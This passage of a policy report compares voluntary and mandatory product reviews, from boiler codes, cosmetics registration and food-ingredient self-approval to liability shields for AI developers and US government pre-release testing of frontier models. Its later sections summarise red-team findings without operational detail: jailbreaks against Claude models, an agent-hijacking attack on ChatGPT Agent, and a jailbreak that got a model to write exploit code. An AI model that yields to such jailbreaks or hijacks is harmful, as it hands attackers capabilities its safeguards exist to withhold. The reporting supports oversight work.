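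This review was compulsory, because European law required a certifier such as TÜV to approve breast implants before a company could sell them. But PIP could choose its certifier and paid for the work, as firms do in many voluntary programs. PIP had gone out of business, so injured women turned to TÜV for compensation.

TÜV maintained that it could not have detected PIP's fraud. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test implants or read a company's business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a product might not comply. The court left the certifier's liability to national law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) thought this might increase the uncertainty.

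National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable over PIP breast implants. German courts dismissed every claim, in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). In France, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay about $3,300 to each of 1,700 women, but an appeals court reversed the decision. France's highest court reopened the case in 2018, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

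In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in a case involving more than 13,000 women and ordered it to pay each plaintiff €3,000. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges said TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) reports that three months later an appeals court in Paris dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs.

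The Aix court's reasoning shows how liability can make a review more thorough, because a certifier that knows a court may ask about gel purchases has a reason to compare them with production. The European Union also regulates reviews directly, through rules adopted in 2017 that require certifiers to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

### More careful reviewers, or fewer?

Making reviewers liable for careless approvals can correct the incentives that a liability shield distorts. In the earlier example, a reviewer that approved a product carelessly would have to pay the 60 that the shielded firm does not. Approving a firm that skipped its precautions would then cost the reviewer an expected 12 (20 percent of 60). The firm gains only 7 by getting the shield without taking precautions, which is less than it would have to pay the reviewer to take that risk. Victims would also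 get full compensation if the product harmed them after a careless approval.

Holding the reviewer liable for careless reviews works only if it has enough money or insurance to pay and victims can prove it was careless. Judges and juries also make mistakes, so a careful reviewer may still have to pay, and its fee is usually tiny compared with the harm a product can do. Suppose a laboratory charges $10,000 to test a product that could cause $50 million in injuries. If even a careful laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance of having to pay for them, its expected loss is $50,000, so it would have to charge much more or turn the product away.

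Accountants have long raised the same concern. The law review note *Liability of a Testing Company to Third Parties* cites an opinion in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that a single blunder could expose accountants to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. But Cardozo was writing about investors' and lenders' financial losses, and courts have generally been more willing to compensate strangers for physical injuries.

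The threat of liability has not driven UL, *Good Housekeeping* or TÜV Rheinland out of certifying products. But these are large, well-known organizations, and we cannot infer from their survival how many smaller laboratories refused risky work or never opened. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's commentary, warns that certifiers could face significant claims from patients and distributors, and that a manufacturer's fraud may not excuse them.

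Implant makers had to pay for certification whatever it cost, but higher fees could drive firms out of a voluntary program. Capping the reviewer's liability and requiring insurance might keep fees affordable while still punishing carelessness.

### Protection for AI developers

In 2025 California considered one of the broadest liability shields yet proposed for AI. Senate Bill 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified product, the defendant could have used the certificate to defeat the lawsuit unless it had acted intentionally. Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill.

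Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets the safety goals, licensed "independent verification organizations" check whether AI systems meet them, and developers choose whether to take part. Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation, that independent experts could revise their standards faster than legislators, and that developers would gain legal certainty by meeting those standards.

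The worked example partly supports this argument, because an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, and victims might struggle to prove which model was involved or what its developer should have done differently. If lawsuits are a weak deterrent in such cases, reducing a developer's liability in exchange for a review that actually enforces precautions could make people safer.

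The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, strongly criticized the original bill. It described a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the bill would have prevented the family from suing either the company or the developer. This liability shield would also have discouraged companies from investigating dangers, because the more they knew, the easier it would be to show that they had caused harm intentionally.

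The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Under the bill, a certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the worst penalty it faced was losing its designation. Fathom wants reviewers to form a "competitive marketplace", but New York's emissions stations became more lenient when they had more competitors.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers for injured consumers, questioned whether developers needed protection from liability, since a developer can already tell a court that it met a respected standard. That evidence should help the developer if the standard is good, but victims shouldn't lose their case because a developer met a poor one. However, a developer can't know in advance how much weight a court will give the evidence, so being able to present it may not be enough to persuade the developer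 to join a review program.

The bill did not win over industry groups either. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and the technology association TechNet wanted the state to build on existing standards bodies. Both also objected that the certifiers would give industry too little say. Giving firms more influence over the certifiers might have gained some of their support, but would also have made capture more likely.

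McNerney agreed to weaken the shield. Under the amended bill, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff could rebut that presumption with evidence. Companies that only used the model would get no protection. This version kept more of the pressure that lawsuits put on firms, though developers might have found it less attractive.

The strongest objections were that the original shield was too broad. A narrower shield could cover only the dangers the reviewer had tested for, and a developer who misled the reviewer could lose it, as a seller can under SAFETY Act Certification. Making the reviewer liable for careless approvals would also help, although the committee read the original defense as protecting "any party", which might have included the certifier.

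### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The California bill became law without the liability shield. Axios's *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring the bill back with a different form of legal protection, but the official summary of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), includes neither immunity nor a presumption of care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, along with another that creates a registry of AI auditors. California has until January 2028 to set up its process for choosing and regulating verification organizations.

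Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared that California's standards would conflict with others still in development.

Other states have moved cautiously. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 directing a legislative commission to study verification organizations, and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program. A bill to license verification organizations has been introduced in the Minnesota Legislature, and an Ohio House committee heard testimony in favor of a voluntary program in March, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026).

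Some proposals would protect developers that publish information, even if they pass no review. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would limit lawsuits over catastrophes such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Quartz (2026) reports that a developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because it required so little. The law firm Steptoe (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in early August.

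The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products and the products make errors. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing its model and how it is supposed to behave. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection | Latest known status |
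|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Have its product certified | Near-total immunity | Replaced by a weaker shield |
| California SB 813, May 2025 version | Have its product certified | Presumption of reasonable care | Shield later removed |
| California SB 813, final version | Nothing; sets up a system for choosing reviewers | None in the official summary | Law since September 2026 |
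| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports | Limits on lawsuits over catastrophes | Not enacted as of August 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish documents about its model | Immunity for certain errors in professional use | In committee in mid-2026 |

Publishing a report gives outsiders something to examine, but a firm can describe precautions it hasn't taken. A liability shield that requires only publication is therefore like the last row of the worked example, where nobody verifies the precautions and the expected harm doubles. The Illinois bill's exception for recklessness would remove the shield for the worst conduct, but not for ordinary carelessness.

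Several newer federal proposals would increase developers' liability. In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing bills on liability and independent testing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

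If lawsuits become easier to win, developers will have more reason to take precautions even without a review. Protection from liability would also be worth more to them, so legislators could require a stricter review in exchange for it.

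## When does a voluntary review become mandatory?

A liability shield rewards firms that pass a review but still lets them refuse it. Legislators can instead make some or all of the review compulsory, sometimes by copying a private standard into law. They may act because too few firms volunteered, because a loophole discredited the voluntary route, or because an agency ran a pilot program and found that it needed new legal powers to continue.

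### Boilers: a private code becomes law

Steam boilers often exploded in 19th-century America. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The insurer also wrote standards for building boilers. The manufacturers' trade association adopted them in 1889, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But a factory could still buy a boiler that did not meet the standards.

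In March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot through three floors and the roof, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts then created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

Ohio, Michigan and other states each wrote their own boiler code and barred the use of boilers that didn't meet it. This made compliance difficult and expensive for manufacturers, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction*. C.E. Gorton, who chaired a society that promoted uniform boiler laws, recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps on it.

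In 1911 ASME appointed a committee to write a single code. The president of a boiler company had proposed the idea, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee, according to ASME. The other members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors.

Some people in the industry did not want the code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure and that several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, objected to state control of boiler design and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

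ASME published the code in 1915 but could not enforce it. States could, and they began to adopt it as law. California manufacturers worried that eastern companies would take over the market. But in the three years after adoption, the state's leading manufacturer built more boilers than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost. One company's success doesn't show that the code caused it, but the code clearly did not ruin the company.

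In 1919 seven chief boiler inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce ASME's boiler code uniformly, with "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. By the early 2000s, 49 states and every Canadian province had written parts of the code into law, according to ASME.

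A legislature that adopts a private code also has to decide who may change it. The State of Missouri's *2019 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2019) requires the state's boiler board to adopt the code with the amendments that ASME's council approves. This keeps the law up to date but gives a private committee power over what the law requires.

A company abused that power in 1971. One of its executives was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code's rules for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The executive helped draft a question to the subcommittee, and the company's salesmen used the answer to tell customers that a competitor's device violated the code. The competitor sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

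### Cosmetics: 50 years of missing data

In 1971 the cosmetics industry's main trade association asked the FDA to start a voluntary program. The agency began registering factories in 1972 and soon asked companies for lists of ingredients and reports of injuries. The review was limited. The FDA did not test products, but it would tell a company if a formula contained a prohibited ingredient, according to the FDA's *The Voluntary Cosmetic Registration Program* (2000).

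Few companies took part. Staats (1978), in *Lack of Authority Hampers Attempts To Increase Cosmetic Safety*, a GAO report to Congress, gives these figures for the end of 1977:

| What the FDA requested | Companies that complied | Estimated number eligible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory registration | 896 | 2,200 | About 40% |
| Ingredient lists | 768 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 15% to 19% |
| Injury reports | 130 | 4,000 to 5,000 | About 3% |

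Companies were least willing to share their most damaging information. They also gained little by taking part, because the FDA did not let them advertise their registration. Some retailers asked the agency whether a company had registered, but no insurer or inspector demanded registration.

The information also went out of date. One hair dye manufacturer gave the FDA formulas for 26 products in April 1973 and stopped making the products that December, but the FDA did not find out for four years.

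Staats asked Congress to give the FDA more power over cosmetics, but Congress did not make registration mandatory. The FDA and the trade association later tried to recruit more companies, partly by reducing paperwork, according to GAO's *Cosmetics Regulation* (1990). Even so, only 778 companies had registered by July 1989, fewer than in 1977. Representative Ron Wyden complained that "anyone could make cosmetics in their bathtub" without telling the FDA, the Roanoke Times reported. The industry replied that its voluntary efforts made further regulation unnecessary.

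Most injuries from cosmetics were mild, which may help explain why Congress felt little urgency. In an FDA survey from the 1970s, about one in 60 participants had an injury that a doctor linked to a cosmetic over three months. Doctors classed 505 of those 589 injuries as mild.

In 2016, the FDA was investigating complaints that WEN, a brand of cleansing conditioner, caused hair loss. The agency had received 127 reports from consumers, but the companies behind the product had received more than 21,000 complaints, which no law required them to report to the FDA.

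By then the FDA had asked Congress to make registration compulsory, and the main trade association also wanted the agency to have more power, according to Packaging World. In December 2022, Congress passed a cosmetics law that requires most companies to register their factories, list their products and ingredients, and report serious injuries, much as the voluntary program had asked them to. The FDA can also order recalls, and it can stop a factory's products from being sold if they are likely to cause serious harm.

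| | Voluntary program | Under the 2022 law, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered factories | 5,176 | 16,398 |
| Listed products | 35,102 | 1,298,361 |

The figures for the voluntary program come from Kozlowski's *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*, and the later figures come from FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products*. Differences in how the two systems count products may explain some of the 37-fold increase, but probably not most of it. Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, also reports that companies now send the agency more than three times as many injury reports as before.

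The law requires companies to supply information, but it does not require anyone to examine each product before sale. FDA warns that registration is not approval, and some small businesses are exempt from registration unless they make higher-risk products, such as those that touch the eye.

### Food ingredients: companies that approve themselves

Since 1958, American food companies have needed the FDA's approval for a new additive unless qualified experts generally recognize its intended use as safe. This exemption, known as GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"), covers ingredients such as vinegar. But a company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

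A company can voluntarily send the FDA a notice explaining why it believes an ingredient is exempt from pre-market approval. If the agency is satisfied, it replies that it has no questions, as it does for engineered crops. If the review goes badly, the company can ask the FDA to end it and may still sell the ingredient if it believes the exemption applies.

In 2013 Thomas Neltner and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of who had made the safety decisions behind 451 of these notices, which companies had submitted between 1997 and 2012:

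| Who judged the ingredient | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 13% |
| A panel of experts that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64% |

None of the decisions came from an independent panel. The same few people served repeatedly, and one sat on 128 of the 290 panels.

Neltner and colleagues did not show that any of the ingredients were unsafe. But the companies in the study had voluntarily shown the FDA their reasoning, and companies that did not may have been less careful.

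In 2022, hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest, which traced the illnesses to an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA evaluated the flour only afterward, and in 2024 it concluded that the exemption did not cover it.

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to decide, without notifying the agency, that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). The rule that the FDA proposed on August 11, 2026 would still let companies make that decision but would require them to notify the agency (Masterson, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). Companies could start selling an ingredient before they sent the notice and continue while the FDA examined it (Arnall Golden Gregory, *Self-GRAS No More?*, 2026). The FDA would consider a company's failure to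 notify when choosing which ingredients to review after sale (Gibson Dunn, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*, 2026).

The rule was still a proposal on December 5, 2026, and the public had until December 9 to comment. It would take effect 60 days after the FDA published a final version, and companies would have another 18 months to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). Even if the FDA published the final version on January 1, 2027, companies would not have to comply until about September 2028.

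GRAS notices may never become mandatory. Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) questions whether the FDA has the legal authority to require them and the capacity to handle them. Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious court challenge. Congress could settle the FDA's authority by passing one of the reform bills described in Akin Gump's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*. The FDA's similar 2001 proposal for engineered crops never took effect.

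### Pre-Cert: a pilot that needed a new law

The FDA must review many medical devices, including some software, before they can be sold. But software companies update their products often, and the law on medical devices dates from 1976. In 2017 the agency started a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could examine a company's methods once and then review each of its products more quickly. Companies could volunteer for this examination, but their products still needed the usual mandatory review during the pilot.

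The FDA admitted nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. If it had asked ten or more for the same information, federal paperwork rules would have required approval from the White House budget office.

FDA first tested the idea on old applications, using a summary of each company's appraisal in place of some documents about how the company developed its software. Short summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not taken part in the appraisals, according to the agency's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

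The FDA then tried the method on new products, but it could use only the legal route for new types of device, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. Any special conditions the agency set for one of these products would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The agency also could not make the companies provide data that the law did not already require, and although they volunteered a great deal of data, it came in forms that were hard to compare.

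Some of the problems were unrelated to the law. The FDA began the appraisals without fixed criteria, so the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that examining a company could not replace checks of cybersecurity or performance in patients for all moderate-risk products.

In September 2022 the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot, concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law, and called for new legislation. Three senators had already questioned the agency's legal authority in 2018, according to Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022), and an expert quoted in RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* felt vindicated.

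Three months later, Congress gave the FDA a much narrower power in the same spending act that contained the cosmetics law. The agency can now approve a plan for future changes to a device, so the company does not need a new review for each change the plan covers. The act did not create the company-wide certification that Pre-Cert had tested.

### Recombinant DNA: review without a general law

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for recombinant-DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. A university that broke them could lose its NIH funding, but a company that took no NIH money could ignore them. In the late 1970s Congress considered bills to cover everyone but passed none.

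NIH invited companies to submit their work voluntarily, and in 1980 it added formal procedures that protected their trade secrets. NIH's guidelines restricted growing engineered bacteria in batches larger than 10 liters, which was far too little to manufacture a drug. Genentech and Eli Lilly, which were using bacteria to make human insulin, asked NIH's advisory committee to review their plans for larger batches.

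NIH could not punish companies that did not participate. It also had no complete list of private laboratories, so it is unclear what share took part. Some local governments made the guidelines compulsory, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which applied them to every laboratory in the city in 1977.

Congress never passed a general law on recombinant DNA research. The disasters that some scientists had feared did not happen, and NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines. Existing laws also covered the products of this research. The FDA approved insulin made with recombinant DNA in 1982, and in 1986 the White House decided that agencies could regulate most biotechnology products without new statutes.

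### Do voluntary programs prepare for law?

Supporters of voluntary programs argue that these programs lead to better laws by producing standards, data and trained reviewers. The boiler code is the best example. By the time most states adopted it, insurers, manufacturers and the Massachusetts board had years of experience with earlier rules. A legislature starting from nothing after the Brockton explosion would probably have written a worse code.

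The failed Pre-Cert pilot also supports the argument. If Congress had written the original idea into law in 2017, the FDA might have had to rely on company appraisals that proved too vague. The pilot revealed the problem while the FDA was still giving every product an ordinary review.

The cosmetics program did less to prepare for mandatory registration. It established what information to ask for but left the FDA with little of it. When the agency closed the program in March 2023, companies had to enter their information again in a new system. This dismayed many who had hoped the old data would carry over, according to Citeline's *FDA Sunsets VCRP, Will Launch New Portal For Mandatory Cosmetics Registration* (2023).

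Neltner and colleagues could document the conflicts of interest only because companies had voluntarily sent the FDA notices for food ingredients. The companies probably did not intend the notices to be used this way.

### Or do firms use them to postpone it?

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett offered a less flattering explanation of voluntary programs in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much to improve voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay the cost of organizing a campaign for a law. Firms can prevent the campaign by improving just enough that it is no longer worthwhile:

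voluntary improvement needed = value of the law to the public − cost of campaigning for it

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign certain to win it would cost 4. If firms voluntarily provide improvements worth 6, the law would add only 4, so the public has no reason to campaign. If campaigning costs 8, firms need to provide only 2. Campaigning costs more when customers are scattered and poorly organized, so firms in those industries can avoid a law by making only small improvements.

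In this example, the public gets 6 whether or not firms prevent a law, because a law worth 10 would have cost it 4 to obtain. Firms gain from preventing the law because they provide 6 instead of 10. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found some evidence for the model in American data from 1988 to 1992. Toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests that firms improved more where a campaign would have been easier to organize.

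But the public has to know what firms are providing. If people believe a program is worth 6 when it is worth only 1, they won't campaign, and they lose 5. This mistake is more likely when a program publishes no participation figures or test results.

The cosmetics industry at times openly treated its program as a way to avoid regulation. An article quoted by Cosmetics & Toiletries after 2005 called participation "one of the best defenses against new regulations". Congress took 44 years to act after the GAO reported how few companies were taking part.

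The industry repeatedly cited the voluntary program as a reason not to legislate, and the program probably helped persuade some members of Congress. But we can't conclude that it caused that delay without knowing what Congress would have done if the program hadn't existed. Congress is slow to pass many laws, and it took years to act on cosmetics even after the industry's main association wanted the FDA to have more power.

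A voluntary program can both prepare for a law and delay it. Voluntary cosmetics registration supplied the outline of the 2022 law and probably also delayed it. A program is more likely to prepare for a law if it tests its standards on real products and publishes the results, including how many firms don't take part.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Harm the public could see | Standard available | What became compulsory |
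|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Frequent deaths with an obvious cause | A detailed code | Meeting the code and passing inspection |
| Cosmetics | Scattered injuries, mostly mild | Mainly a list of information to submit | Registration, product lists and injury reports |
| Food ingredients | Occasional illness, often hard to trace | A legal test that companies apply themselves | Nothing yet; notice under the proposed rule |
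| Pre-Cert | None linked to the pilot | Criteria still in development | Nothing |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Detailed NIH guidelines | Nothing nationwide for private laboratories |

Boilers were the only case that combined obvious, repeated harm with a detailed standard that legislators could adopt, and the only one in which examination of the product became compulsory. Boiler manufacturers also had a reason to support a common code once they faced a different one in each state. Recombinant-DNA research had a detailed standard, but without an accident Congress had less reason to impose it on companies.

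Visible harm can make a review mandatory even without a standard that everyone accepts. The sulfanilamide deaths, for example, led Congress to require safety evidence for new drugs in 1938. With only a handful of cases, it is hard to say which of these conditions matters most.

The cases are also a biased sample. Historians and lawyers write about the boiler code because it became law, and they write less about voluntary programs that closed quietly or continued without incident. The EPA ended 33/50 and Performance Track without making them compulsory, and UL's listing of household lamps is still voluntary under federal law after more than a century.

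To estimate how often voluntary reviews become mandatory, researchers would have to identify many programs as they begin and follow all of them, including those that are later forgotten. Until someone does this, the boiler code shows that a voluntary standard can become a strong law, but not that the AI testing bills now before legislators are likely to pass.

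## How has voluntary review of AI models worked since 2024?

Review of AI models before release began with promises that no agency checked. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had committed to testing their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts. Eight more companies made the same commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The testing commitment covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and a company that broke it faced no set penalty.

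In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to grade the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero.

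These scores partly measure how much companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but never describes how would get a zero, and it has some reason to keep its defenses secret from thieves. But outsiders could not tell it from a company that had done nothing.

### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release.

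One early test shows how little effect a review's findings could have. The American institute and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The American testers tried publicly known techniques for getting around the model's safeguards, called jailbreaks, and most worked. The two institutes published their results in November, about four weeks after the release. They called the findings preliminary and did not say whether Anthropic should have delayed the release.

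The agreements survived a change of president. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute CAISI that June. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the administration also renegotiated the two agreements to reflect its own priorities. After adding three more in May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers.

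The tests focus on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what controls might follow a bad result.

CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST's notice does not separate tests before release from tests afterward, or give any results. Some of the models were still unreleased in May 2026, but developers may have held them back because they were unfinished or too expensive to run, rather than because of CAISI's evaluations.

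Meta was not among the five developers. It was expected to attend a White House briefing on the government's testing plans in August 2026, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and it signed the AI safety accord in September. Neither the briefing nor the accord committed Meta to submit a model for testing.

### What CAISI can do with a finding

CAISI can tell a developer about a problem, but it cannot order a repair, delay a launch or fine anyone. A warning can be enough when the problem is clear and easy to fix. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported it fixed the flaws within one business day.

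Anthropic gave a similar account in September 2025. American and British government testers had examined successive versions of its safeguards and found a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic said it restructured the safeguards as a result. Both companies have an interest in showing that cooperation works, and a company is less likely to publicize a finding it ignored.

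CAISI can also share what it learns with the rest of the government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in its tests, so a worrying result can reach officials with legal powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, is in the same department as CAISI. A developer that submits a model may therefore be giving evidence to an agency that can restrict it.

Publishing review results would put pressure on a developer even if the reviewer had no legal power. In June 2026, however, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. During a pause, customers and researchers have only the developer's account of a review.

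### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and are "covered frontier models".
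2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building would be covered.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses before attackers get similar tools.

An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The law firm adds that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because a general release usually comes after the partners get access.

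Developers have few ways to dispute a decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the evidence is classified and that the order does not define a standard for designating models. The order also creates no rights that companies can enforce against the government in court. When the NSA rated computer systems under the Orange Book, companies could read the criteria, though they argued over the vague ones.

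The clause ruling out mandatory licensing covers only what "this section" of the order authorizes, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against a model, and it did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

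On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to a company statement that the software developer Willison reproduced on a blog. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

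Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could already get from other models whatever the jailbreak gave them. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's.

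Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It reports that the classifier succeeds more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

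The dispute exposed the lack of a common standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
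- How easily could someone discover it?

Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first question. A standard like this could stop officials from overreacting to minor jailbreaks, but the companies writing it would benefit if it classified most jailbreaks as minor.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, help from its technical staff during tests, and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. This could make the tests more thorough, but it would also make the testers more dependent on a company they are supposed to judge.

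### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Then two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

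Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview that began on June 26. Axios reported that the government had approved the participating companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Approving a company's customers gives an agency much more power than receiving a list of them.

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the highest level of hacking risk in the company's own safety rules. In tests on the software behind Chrome and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model.

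CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI staff met with officials. The administration cleared the model on July 7, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

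### The unpublished framework

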